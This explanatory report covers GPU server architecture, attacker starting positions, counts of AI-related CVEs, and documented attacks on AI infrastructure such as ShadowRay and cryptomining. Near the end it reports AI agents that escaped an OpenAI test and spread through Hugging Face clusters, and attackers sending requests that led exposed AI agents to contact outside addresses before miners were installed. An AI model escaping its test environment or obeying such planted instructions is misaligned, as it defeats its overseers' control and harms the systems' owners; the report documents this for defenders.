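# Attacks on GPUs and AI accelerators as a route into enterprise systems

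## The parts of a GPU server and the boundaries between them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with thousands of small cores, built for graphics and now the main chip for training and running AI models. It is one kind of AI accelerator, a term for any chip specialised for AI calculations, including Google's TPUs and the neural processors in phones. Companies install GPUs in servers or rent them by the hour, and they often let several teams or customers run programs on the same chip. Someone who is only allowed to run a program on an AI chip, or who can only reach the equipment around it, might be able to take control of the server and the systems behind it. Whether they can depends largely on which parts of the server check what they receive from one another.

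The host is the server around the GPU, with its own CPU, memory and operating system. Huq, Lin and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats* that a CPU has a few cores suited to long, varied sequences of instructions, while a GPU applies simple calculations to large amounts of data at once. The GPU therefore needs the host to load its programs, send it data and collect the results, and each exchange crosses a boundary.

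In security engineering, one component trusts another when it acts on the other's data or commands without checking them. This trust is a liability, because an attacker who takes over the trusted component can influence whatever relies on it.

### One request, from the application to the chip

When an employee types a question into a company chatbot, for example, the text goes to an application on the host that has already loaded a language model. The application has no special rights on the machine. It trusts the libraries its developers chose and the model file they gave it, but it should not trust the employee's text.

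The application usually runs in a container, a packaged program that shares the host's kernel (the core of the operating system, with full control of the machine) but should see only its own files and processes. To use a GPU, the container also needs some files from the host. Linux presents each GPU to programs as a device file, and NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU User Guide* (2021) lists one such file for each physical GPU plus several that serve the whole machine. Software on the host has to add these files to the container as it starts, along with libraries that match the host's driver. On NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this with the rights of root, the account with complete control of a Linux machine. The host's security therefore depends on the toolkit reading a container's settings correctly and giving the container access only to what it should have.

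Inside the container, the application calls user-level libraries. NVIDIA's libraries are part of CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, and they turn an instruction such as "multiply these matrices" into commands for the chip. They run in the application's own process with the same rights, so they can't stop a hostile program from bypassing them and accessing the device files directly.

The first real check is one layer down, in the driver. This is the software the host's operating system uses to control the accelerator, and part of it runs in the kernel. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) describes this kernel driver as the main mediator between users and the hardware: it allocates GPU memory, submits commands, moves data in and out, and keeps processes from accessing each other's data on the chip. It serves every container and user on the machine at once, so it has to treat each call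 from the layers above as potentially hostile. Because it also has the kernel's full privileges, a bug in the driver is in practice a bug in the operating system.

NVIDIA's GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards contain their own small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, it can take over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU. An NVIDIA note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes the driver as having two portions, one on the host CPU and one on the GSP. The interface between them is large, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) decoded 1,588 types of command for it on the H100, a data-centre GPU.

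These two halves don't check each other equally. The GSP's firmware (the software built into a device) arrives with the host's driver, but on the H100 another small processor checks NVIDIA's digital signature before the GSP starts, so a hijacked host cannot simply substitute its own firmware. The host checks less of what it receives from the GPU. Its kernel driver reads data structures in host memory that the GPU can write, and Lin and colleagues call those structures implicitly trusted. The driver's developers apparently assumed that anything from the GPU came from NVIDIA's own firmware. NVIDIA publishes little documentation on the on-board processors, so outsiders understand them only partly. Gu and colleagues inferred the processors' roles by instrumenting the open parts of the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

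### Page tables and GPU memory

The chip now runs the model's calculations on the employee's question. Each process on the GPU has its own range of addresses. When a program uses an address, the GPU's memory management unit looks it up in a page table to find the matching physical memory location. The page table therefore determines which memory the program can reach. One user's program can't reach another's data because none of its addresses translate to the locations that hold that data.

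Lin and colleagues explain that on recent NVIDIA chips, the page table has four or five levels and divides memory into pages of 2 MB, 64 KB or 4 KB. The memory unit walks down the levels until it finds an entry, which holds a physical page number and some flags, including one that makes the page read-only. Another field records whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so a GPU page table can also point to host memory.

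The kernel driver fills in these tables and stores them in GPU memory, on the same chips that hold the users' models and data. Only the tables' own entries prevent user programs from accessing them. A program that could alter the right entry in its own table could give itself access to any memory location on the card, which is why researchers who study bit flips in GPU memory pay close attention to where the tables are stored.

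That memory comes in two main types. GDDR, common in workstation cards, consists of separate chips on the circuit board around the GPU. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most data-centre cards use, consists of stacked chips inside the same package as the GPU. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested each have 80 GB of HBM. They exclude direct probing of HBM from their list of realistic attacks because opening the package would probably destroy the silicon. Some cloud providers also rent out workstation cards. Lin and colleagues found two that offer the A6000 and A4000, both of which use GDDR.

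With unified virtual memory, the CPU and GPU share one range of addresses and the driver moves pages to whichever side uses them, so programs do not have to copy data between host and card explicitly. When GPU memory fills up, the driver moves the least recently used pages back to the host.

None of this protects a GPU user from the host. The host can normally reach the GPU's control registers and memory through parts of its own address range, and Gu and colleagues note that an administrator can freely read and change both. Anyone who gains root on the host therefore controls the GPU too. Confidential computing, which runs a program in hardware-protected memory that the server's operator cannot read, is meant to block this access.

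### The way back: DMA and the IOMMU

When the answer is ready, a copy engine on the GPU writes it into host memory by direct memory access (DMA). DMA lets a device read and write host memory without going through the CPU, so the CPU doesn't have to copy gigabytes of data. But DMA also bypasses the CPU's page tables, which normally keep programs out of each other's memory. The *VFIO* chapter of the Linux kernel documentation, which covers giving programs direct access to devices, describes DMA as by far the most critical part of device security, because a device that can read and write system memory puts the integrity of the whole machine at risk.

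The IOMMU is a hardware unit that protects host memory by limiting which parts of it a device can reach by DMA. The host's kernel sets which pages each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks access to the rest. When a GPU program uses a host address, the GPU's own table and then the IOMMU's must both allow the access. Many IOMMUs were first built to translate addresses for devices that could handle only a limited range, and designers added isolation later.

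The IOMMU cannot always isolate devices individually. Some cards combine several functions that can reach one another without going through the IOMMU, and some bridges make every device behind them look like one. Linux therefore sorts devices into groups and treats the group as the smallest unit it can isolate. The Linux kernel documentation also describes a mode with no IOMMU protection, for uses where an administrator accepts unsafe DMA.

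A more basic limit is that an IOMMU checks the addresses a device writes to, but not the data it writes. The driver and the GPU have to share some host memory to work together. The GPU can write any values into that shared memory, so the driver has to check them.

The application then reads the result, turns it into text and sends the employee a reply.

### The equipment around the GPU

Two other computers in the server play no part in the calculation, and both have considerable power over it.

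The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board for remote administration, which works even when the server is off. According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, an administrator of the DGX B300, an NVIDIA GPU server, can use the BMC's web page to turn the power on or off, use the server's console, update firmware, manage user accounts, and see an inventory of the GPUs with their firmware versions. The BMC also offers media redirection, which lets the server use a disc on the administrator's computer as if it were in a local drive. The host has little defence against any of this, because the BMC works beneath the operating system. The host can also act on the BMC, and NVIDIA's instructions have an administrator change the BMC's network address from the host's command line as root.

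A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Cloud operators can use one to run networking, storage and firewall functions outside the host, where a customer who controls the host should not be able to switch them off. The host trusts a DPU in this role with all the traffic that passes through it. NVIDIA's DPU, BlueField, has its own BMC, with power control and a remote serial console.

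The networks are usually separate. An NVIDIA reference design for the DGX B200 connects eight ports to the fabric that links GPU servers, uses BlueField cards to reach the storage and management networks, and reaches the BMC over another network outside the normal data path. BlueField cards are DPUs, which can serve as a security barrier, but in this design they run in a mode that makes them behave as ordinary network adapters.

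### Ways of sharing one GPU

A single chatbot may leave much of an expensive chip idle, so operators divide GPUs among tenants, the customers or teams that share the same hardware. Some of the methods rely on virtual machines, simulated computers that each run their own operating system under a supervisor program, the hypervisor. NVIDIA's products offer five arrangements:

- In time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip; each process has its own page table, but NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns of no memory or fault isolation between the shares.
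- Concurrent processes run on the chip at the same moment through a common server program, with separate address spaces but, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, only limited containment of errors.
- Hardware partitions, which NVIDIA sells as Multi-Instance GPU or MIG, split one chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own path through the memory system.
- Virtual GPUs let several virtual machines use one card under a manager on the hypervisor, and each has NVIDIA's assurance of exclusive use of a fixed share of GPU memory.
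- A whole card per tenant, or pass-through, assigns the physical GPU to one virtual machine, whose own driver then controls it, as NVIDIA describes.

Operators can combine these, for instance by time-slicing a hardware partition. Tenants who each have a whole card don't share GPU memory at the same time, but they may still share the host, its BMC and its network cards.

### Four starting positions for an attacker

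In the first position, the attacker can run ordinary code on the GPU but has no administrative rights. A cloud customer or a researcher on a shared university cluster has this level of access, as does an intruder who has broken into a web application that uses a GPU. The kernel driver and the GPU's page tables limit what the attacker's code can reach.

An attacker can supply a malicious container image for someone else's server to run. As in the first position, a program inside the container may reach the GPU. But the container software on the host, which runs as root, also reads the image's files and settings before any program inside it starts, so the attacker may never need to use the GPU.

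Access to the management network means being able to send traffic to BMCs and similar controllers. An attacker doesn't need an account on the server or a program running on its GPUs. How hard this access is to get depends on how the owner sets up the network. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B200* recommends a dedicated, isolated network for the BMC port, or at least a separate virtual network if no dedicated one is available. An attacker on an office laptop should then be unable to reach the BMC. If a company connects its BMCs to the general network, everyone on that network has this access.

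Technicians, data-centre staff, people who handle the hardware in transit, and thieves can all have physical access. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who can remove and reattach GPUs, load different firmware onto them, and watch or alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. A remote attacker who already controls the host can also do some of these things.

An attacker can move from one position to another in a single attack. Someone who starts with a program on the GPU and becomes root on the host can then change the BMC's settings from inside the server.

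### CVE and CVSS

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Its number lets researchers, vendors and administrators refer to the same flaw without confusion. An entry is evidence that a flaw exists, but it does not by itself show that anyone has exploited it.

Many entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale, where 7 or above is high and 9 or above is critical. Assessors calculate the score from fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw (across a network, by already running code on the machine, or by touching the hardware), what rights the attack requires, whether a victim has to do something first, and how badly the attack harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1 of the standard, an easily exploited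 flaw that gives anyone on the network full control of a system scores 9.8. If the attacker first needs an ordinary account on the machine, the same control scores 7.8. The lower score makes sense for a server that only a few employees can log in to, but less so for a shared GPU server, where every tenant runs code by design.

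## What the count of AI vulnerabilities measures

The claim that more than half of recorded AI vulnerabilities are in accelerator hardware comes from a single count of CVE entries. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (2026), Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched a database of 330,239 entries and judged that 6,086 of them, disclosed from 2018 to 2025, directly affected AI systems. They placed 3,127 of these (51.4%) in a category called "GPU and AI hardware".

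They used a keyword filter to pick out candidate entries, then a language model to check whether each one concerned AI, give a confidence score and assign it to one or more of eight categories. They don't report the keywords, the confidence they required or any estimate of how often the model was wrong, so outsiders can't repeat the count. Because the categories overlap, the eight totals add up to 8,204 rather than 6,086. A flaw in a CUDA library, for instance, might count both as hardware and as part of a machine-learning framework.

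The authors work for TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, which sells products for protecting AI systems. TrendAI's sales page, *AI Raises the Stakes. Win the VulnOps Game*, quotes the 51.4% figure next to descriptions of those products. The company gains from a large total and also decided what to include, though that is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

### What the hardware category contains

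The "hardware" category consists mostly of software. Girnus and colleagues describe it as NVIDIA drivers, CUDA libraries, virtual GPU software and DGX platforms, and only the DGX servers are physical products. The typical flaw they describe is a memory error that lets an attacker gain privileges or break out of a container. An administrator can usually fix such a flaw by installing an update, which is rarely true of a defect in the chip itself.

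The description also suggests that NVIDIA accounts for more of the category than it can. *nvidia Vulnerabilities*, a page on the tracking site RadicalNotion.AI, counts 993 CVE entries for all of NVIDIA's products since 2006. Even if all of them fell within the eight years and belonged in the category, they would make up less than a third of its 3,127 entries. Unless the tracker has missed many NVIDIA entries, more than 2,100 entries in the category must concern other companies' products. Girnus and colleagues don't break the category down by vendor, but these entries probably concern graphics drivers from AMD and Intel and the GPU drivers in phones, and much of that code will never run on a company's AI server.

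### A majority over eight years, but not in 2025

Girnus and colleagues don't give the number of hardware entries for 2025, but their forecast for 2026 implies it. They expect 1,000 to 1,300, which they describe as a rise of 10% to 43%. Dividing 1,000 by 1.10 and 1,300 by 1.43 gives about 909 both times. The same calculation for tools built on large language models (LLMs) gives 756, the figure they publish for 2025, so the method seems sound. They found 2,130 AI entries of all kinds that year, so hardware made up about 43% of them.

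Hardware entries rose by a reported 21.6% between 2024 and 2025, so there were about 748 in 2024, or 47% of that year's total. That leaves 1,470 for 2018 to 2023, or 62% of the 2,373 AI entries in that period. Hardware's share then fell below half as researchers reported more flaws in other AI software.

It was still the largest category in 2025. Girnus and colleagues write that LLM tools now dominate, but they were discussing data on severe flaws, and the severity figures do look quite different:

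| Category | Entries, 2018–2025 | Share of 6,086 | Entries in 2025 | High or critical, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | about 909 | 18% (about 563) |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | about 482 | 32.9% (about 534) |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | 756 | 45.1% (about 561) |

LLM tools produced about as many severe flaws as hardware did, from fewer than half as many entries.

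### Missing scores

The severe counts in the table depend on the 18% being a share of all hardware entries, not only of those with a CVSS score. Girnus and colleagues don't state which it is, but all entries is the better guess. Across the whole dataset, 48.9% of scored entries are high or critical, yet none of the eight categories reaches that figure, which would be odd if their percentages also covered only scored entries. If the 18% does cover only scored entries, there are fewer than 563 severe hardware flaws.

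The count probably treats every flaw without a score as not severe, and 2,829 of the 6,086 flaws have no score, so the hardware category may look less severe than it is. *nvidia Vulnerabilities* gives an average of 7.1 for NVIDIA's scored flaws, which is just inside the high band. But *What is the nvidia CNA?*, a page on the same tracking site, reports that only 67.6% of the entries NVIDIA itself has published include a score.

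Many scores are missing because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores and technical details to CVE entries, has fallen behind. The security company Zafran found that the NVD fully analysed only 28% of new entries in 2025, down from 46.2% in 2024.

Information on the type of flaw is even scarcer. Girnus and colleagues had it for only 664 entries, about 11% of the total. The most common type was cross-site scripting, a flaw in web pages, so those 664 entries probably include many web-based AI tools and relatively few drivers.

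The summaries of severity contain errors too. Girnus and colleagues correctly report that the 1,593 severe flaws are 26.2% of all AI entries, but elsewhere they give 26.2% as the share of scored entries, which is actually 48.9%. On its sales page, TrendAI makes the opposite mistake by giving 48.9% as the share of AI CVEs that are high or critical, without limiting it to scored entries.

### Other counts

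TrendAI had published a much lower total two months earlier. Its January 2026 post *Introducing ÆSIR*, about its AI system for finding vulnerabilities, gave 2,986 AI entries since 2018, with just over 1,000 in 2025. The company had used language models to verify those as well. The March total is 3,100 higher. That difference is close to the size of the entire hardware category, so the January count may have left out most drivers. TrendAI doesn't explain the difference in its description of the method.

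Other companies' figures for 2025 vary just as widely. Zafran estimates 1,418 entries for AI frameworks, tools with AI built in, and software that runs models. *Patch, track, repeat*, a review of the year by Cisco's threat research group Talos, gives 330, up from 168 in 2024. Talos searched for product names such as PyTorch and ChatGPT and for phrases such as "prompt injection", but used no terms for GPUs, CUDA or NVIDIA.

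None of these counts can confirm the hardware share, because none reports hardware separately. They do show how much the result depends on the definition of an AI vulnerability. The same GPU driver may run a video game on one machine and a language model on another, so whether a flaw in it counts as an AI vulnerability is up to the person counting. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had a group of language-model agents sort entries into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on the models themselves. A flaw in a GPU driver could reasonably go in either of the first two groups.

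### Why there are so many hardware entries

The kind of code involved is part of the explanation. Drivers and accelerator libraries have to be fast and work close to the hardware, so developers tend to write them in languages that leave memory management to the programmer. A small mistake can then let a program write past the end of a buffer or use memory that the system has already reassigned. Girnus and colleagues found mostly errors of this sort among the few entries in the hardware category with a known weakness type. This is a good reason to expect many flaws in any large driver, but it can't explain the sharp rise after 2023, since drivers were no safer before.

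NVIDIA's own reporting adds to the total. The company is a CVE Numbering Authority, which lets it issue CVE numbers for flaws in its own products, and it has published 822 entries since 2016, according to *What is the nvidia CNA?*. A vendor that numbers the flaws it fixes will have a longer public record than one that fixes them without numbering them, even if its products are no worse. But NVIDIA's reporting explains only a small part of the category in 2025. stack.watch, a site that draws on NVD data, lists 174 NVIDIA entries for that year, about a fifth of the estimated 909. That could be an undercount because of the NVD backlog, and some of the 174 concern applications rather than drivers.

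Researchers also find more flaws when they look harder. The number of AI entries rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, a spike that Girnus and colleagues call artificial and attribute to Google's audits of its machine-learning framework, TensorFlow.

NVIDIA's products have since received similar attention. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that rewards researchers for reporting flaws, has handled 35 AI-related cases, 15 of which (43%) involved NVIDIA. In May 2025 the programme's hacking contest, Pwn2Own Berlin, included an AI category for the first time. According to Trend Micro's *State of AI Security Report 1H 2025* (2025), contestants found 28 previously unknown flaws, seven of them in that category, and successfully attacked NVIDIA's Triton software for serving models and its Container Toolkit.

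The 15 NVIDIA cases, sometimes quoted alongside the 51.4%, are weak evidence about hardware. TrendAI's January post lists eight NVIDIA findings reported through the programme. All are in application software, such as the robotics model Isaac GR00T and the storage system AIStore, and none is in a GPU driver. Incomplete fixes can also raise the count. NVIDIA patched two flaws in Isaac GR00T in August 2025, but TrendAI's researchers bypassed both patches, and the bypasses received their own CVE numbers in November.

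Changes in the Linux kernel's reporting probably had a larger effect on the hardware category. The kernel's developers became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Linux includes drivers for AMD and Intel GPUs, so fixes to those drivers now receive CVEs too. One such entry in the public vulnerability database GCVE, *CVE-2025-40334* (2025), concerns an AMD driver that failed to check the address and size of a buffer supplied by a program. Another concerns a missing check in AMD's display code, which matters little on a server without a monitor.

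It is unknown whether TrendAI's filter picked up entries like these, but the yearly counts are consistent with it. Hardware entries averaged 245 a year from 2018 to 2023, then jumped to about 748 in 2024, the year the kernel's policy changed. Kernel entries are often published without a severity score, as the first AMD example was, so their inclusion would also help explain why only 18% of the category ranks as severe.

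The kernel's policy can't have created the majority, though, because hardware already made up 62% of AI entries before 2024. This argument holds only if Girnus and colleagues dated entries by publication, because the kernel's developers also gave old bugs CVE numbers from earlier years. Girnus and colleagues appear to have used publication dates, since their totals for all CVEs from 2023 to 2025 are within 4% of Epoch AI's, which are based on those dates.

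### AI bug-finding and the surge of 2026

The forecast for 2026 was out of date within months. Epoch AI's monthly count of new CVEs in all kinds of software rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. By 5 December the year's total was about 109,000, compared with 47,800 in all of 2025.

AI tools for finding flaws are a major cause of the jump. Epoch AI links its start to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The model had already gone to selected partners so they could search their own software. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it had helped identify more than ten thousand high or critical bugs, not all of them public. OpenAI started a similar programme in May.

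NVIDIA's figures have risen in the same way. stack.watch lists 418 entries for 2026 up to mid-November, already more than twice the 2025 figure. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the company fixed 14 flaws in its drivers and virtual GPU software in May. On 30 September it disclosed 114. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, places 98 of these in the display driver, with 63 rated high severity and 35 medium. Some of the people looking for these flaws also use AI, and NVIDIA credits an automated discovery engine from the Chinese company Tencent among the outside finders.

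Girnus and colleagues had forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI entries for all of 2026. If AI products have kept their 2025 share of 4.42% of all CVEs, there were already about 4,800 AI entries by early December.

It is harder to tell how the hardware share has changed, because reports of other AI flaws have soared too. EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* reports figures from the security company Kaspersky for the first half of 2026 that cover language models, AI tools and plugins but not GPUs. NVIDIA's total has also become a less reliable measure of flaws in its hardware. None of the NVIDIA entries that stack.watch lists from 13 October to 17 November is in the GPU driver, and eight are in Slurm, which schedules jobs on large groups of servers.

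A rising count means that administrators have far more patches to install, and attackers can study each disclosure to find unpatched servers. It doesn't mean that the products became less safe over the year, because many of the flaws had been in the code for some time and a disclosed flaw usually comes with a fix.

### How many of these flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers disclose. The security firm VulnCheck found that fewer than 1% of vulnerabilities were used in real attacks in 2025, CIO Dive reported. VulnCheck's figure for 2026 is about 1.4%, according to Clubic's November article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The two percentages may have been calculated differently, so they don't necessarily show an increase.

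The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the main public record of such attacks, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. *nvidia Vulnerabilities* lists 993 entries for NVIDIA and reports that none is in the catalogue. Cisco Talos counted 241 additions to the catalogue in 2025, or about one for every 200 of that year's 48,196 new CVEs. At that rate, about five of NVIDIA's entries would be in the catalogue.

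The same tracker lists public exploit code for 30 NVIDIA flaws, but that isn't evidence of attacks. VulnCheck found that AI wrote much of the new exploit code published in 2025, and that much of it didn't work.

Attackers have exploited flaws in AI software in general, though estimates of how many are rough. Zafran reports that CISA added at least 13 AI-related flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws in 2025. Zafran's total for the year is 883, far above the 241 that Cisco Talos counted, so Zafran may have drawn on a broader list. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by Expel, which monitors customers' networks for attacks, tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs and puts the actual risk of exploitation at 4.2%.

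An attacker might not bother with a GPU driver because most driver flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine, and there are many easier ways in. Of the 241 additions in 2025, 54 were in firewalls, remote-access systems and other network equipment, much of which companies connect directly to the internet.

The lack of recorded attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has detected an attack and reported it. A tenant who used a driver flaw to take over a shared server might leave few traces, and the cloud provider might not publish what it found.

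Attackers have used some accelerator flaws. CISA's catalogue includes several in the drivers for Qualcomm's Adreno and Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, and one in management-controller firmware that many server makers use. Cisco Talos also mentions CVE-2026-21385, a memory flaw in 234 Qualcomm chipsets that attackers were already exploiting when Google addressed it in Android. A malicious phone app can often call the GPU driver directly, much as a tenant's program can on a shared GPU server.

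## Why attackers want GPU servers

Since at least September 2023, criminals have been breaking into servers that run AI. The strongest evidence is that they have taken computing time, along with passwords and access keys they found on the machines. There is much less evidence that they steal models, read prompts or tamper with answers, although some had enough access to do all three.

### The ShadowRay campaigns

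The best-documented attacks on GPU clusters (groups of machines that work together) came through Ray, open-source software that distributes AI work across them. Users submit jobs to Ray through a network interface, and in the versions that attackers targeted, Ray ran any job it received without requiring a password. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considered this intended behaviour because its documentation tells users to run Ray only inside a controlled network. The behaviour is still listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, with a critical severity score of 9.8 and a note that the vendor disputes it.

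In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were submitting their own jobs to Ray clusters that anyone on the internet could reach. It named the campaign ShadowRay and found hundreds of compromised clusters, the earliest trace dating from 5 September 2023. Ray keeps a history of its jobs, so the researchers could see some of what the attackers had done. They had installed cryptocurrency miners, opened connections for sending further commands, and copied password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack. The machines also held database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and Stripe accounts. Oligo's evidence shows that the attackers could reach these credentials, but not which ones they used.

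Oligo estimated that the affected machines could be worth almost a billion dollars. The estimate seems to be based on cloud rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for one machine, so it doesn't measure the victims' losses or the attackers' profit.

A different group was using the same interface in November 2025, and may have started in September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo's account of this second campaign, describes cryptocurrency miners running on a cluster of more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also took credentials that gave them full control of a company's production database. They used some of the clusters to flood other sites with traffic and to look for more Ray servers to infect.

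Ray still had no fixed version, and many vulnerability scanners ignore vulnerabilities listed as disputed. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That total includes decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

### Computing time

Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by doing large amounts of calculation, so they profit most when someone else pays for the hardware and electricity. GPU time is expensive. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour. Shortages have since raised prices. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 have tripled in price.

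Even so, many of the miners on AI servers mainly use the CPU. The most common one, XMRig, usually mines Monero, whose designers chose mining calculations that suit CPUs. When Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three AI services, it found mining software on two, and in both cases the attackers had tuned the CPU for it. Other attackers target the GPU. The second ShadowRay group looked for A100s and later switched to a miner built for GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes malware that targets servers running ComfyUI, an image-generation program, and sets each NVIDIA GPU to accept only one process at a time. A miner that starts first can therefore block the owner's work.

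Reports of attacks on "AI infrastructure" also include many machines that may have no GPU. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, found mining malware called PoeLLM on more than 3,400 servers, according to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026). Most of the victims seemed to run AI software such as Ollama, which runs models locally, or LiteLLM, a gateway that doesn't need a GPU because it passes requests to models elsewhere. Hundreds of the other servers ran a PDF converter or a tool for hosting source code.

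Attackers can also steal inference, the work a model does to answer a request. Their requests take up GPU time if the model runs on the victim's own server, or add to the victim's bill if the victim only runs a gateway to a commercial model. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that several groups sent their own AI work through exposed services, which gave them free computing that was hard to trace back to them.

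Other attackers resell the access they steal. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, ran decoy AI services that recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Attackers typically tried to test a newly exposed service two to eight hours after public scanning found it.

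Session counts like this are a poor measure of crime because researchers probe decoys too. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025 from a campaign that targeted Ollama and other software. It concluded that security researchers or bug hunters were probably responsible. The marketplace is stronger evidence than session counts that stolen inference has buyers.

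### Access keys, models and private data

Access keys are the best-documented target after computing time. Microsoft found that intruders on a LiteLLM gateway copied keys for model providers, then used a stolen database password to collect more. On a server running RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents, intruders altered the application to send them each new key an administrator entered. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency miner on that server, so the keys were probably the only goal.

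Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes an extortion group that broke into a cloud-hosted AI development platform in the first half of 2026. The group started with one service account (an identity that software uses to log in) and stole thousands of secrets, including customers' credentials.

The evidence that attackers steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, is weaker. Weights are worth stealing because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Lumelsky and Elbaz found proprietary models on some of the hijacked machines, and one server had access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They write that the attackers could have stolen the models, but don't report observing any theft.

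Intruders may also be able to read users' prompts. Through one exposed Ray dashboard, Oligo's researchers could watch a model handle a user's query as it arrived, and an intruder could have done the same. Cohen and Fogel warn that conversations with a model can contain source code and customer information, but they give no example of a theft.

### Tampering, disruption and further attacks

An attacker who controls the server could also change a model's answers or corrupt it during training. Oligo raised both possibilities but reported no case of either. It also noted that some of the exposed Hugging Face tokens would have let an attacker replace a company's published models. The RAGFlow break-in shows that attackers do modify AI applications that are in use, though the aim there was to collect keys. An attacker who controls a DPU might instead be able to alter data on its way to or from the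 server.

There is one documented attempt to hold a company's AI files to ransom. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes malware, found by the security company Sysdig in July 2026, that encrypts about 180 types of file, including the main formats for model weights, training data and the indexes that models search. A victim without backups might have to pay or repeat the training. The malware couldn't copy data out, so the attackers couldn't have used it to steal files and threaten to publish them. Sysdig observed a single session and didn't identify any other victims, so it is too early to call this a trend.

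Mining can also disrupt the owners' work. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw criminal groups competing for the same machines and often shutting down that work along with rival miners.

Attackers also use the servers to launch further attacks. PoeLLM makes each infected machine search for new victims, much as the second ShadowRay campaign did, and the keys on an AI server may give access to other parts of the company's network. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that outside researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks on LiteLLM. An ordinary server would work for all these purposes, so the GPU may have little to do with why an attacker chose the machine.

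### What is unusual about the target

A shared GPU server is meant to run other people's code. An administrator has good reason to worry when an ordinary web server starts an unfamiliar program, but a GPU cluster starts new programs all day. The ShadowRay attackers submitted their jobs the same way everyone else did. An attacker can also rent a share of a GPU and run code on it without breaking in.

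Models and data from the internet bring in more untrusted code. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run commands when a program loads the file. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, and the intruders spread from there to several clusters, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*. The intruders were AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test.

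AI agents give attackers another route because they act on text, and some can run commands on the server. Wiz ran decoy AI services for 90 days and saw attackers send requests that apparently told an agent to contact an outside address, so the attackers could confirm that it had obeyed. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. Wiz didn't capture the wording of these requests and inferred it from the commands that followed.

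Security software on the host can monitor little of what the GPU does. It typically records which programs start, which files they open, and which network connections and system calls they make. It can detect a program sending work to the GPU driver, but the calculation then runs on the GPU's own cores and in its own memory. NVIDIA's monitoring tools report how busy and hot the chip is and how much memory is in use, but those readings aren't enough to tell whether the chip is training a model or mining cryptocurrency.

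Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a miner that Ray's own monitoring missed. Programs on a hijacked cluster were using 23.9 GB of GPU memory, but Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as 0% busy because it didn't count the miner's separate process. A tool that queried the GPU directly might have detected the load. Attackers can also make a busy GPU look normal. In one case in Wiz's review of early 2026, a miner displayed a fake message about a training job.

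So far the limited view has probably mattered less than it might seem, because the known miners also left traces on the host, such as unfamiliar processes and connections to mining services. It would matter more in an attack that stayed mostly on the GPU.

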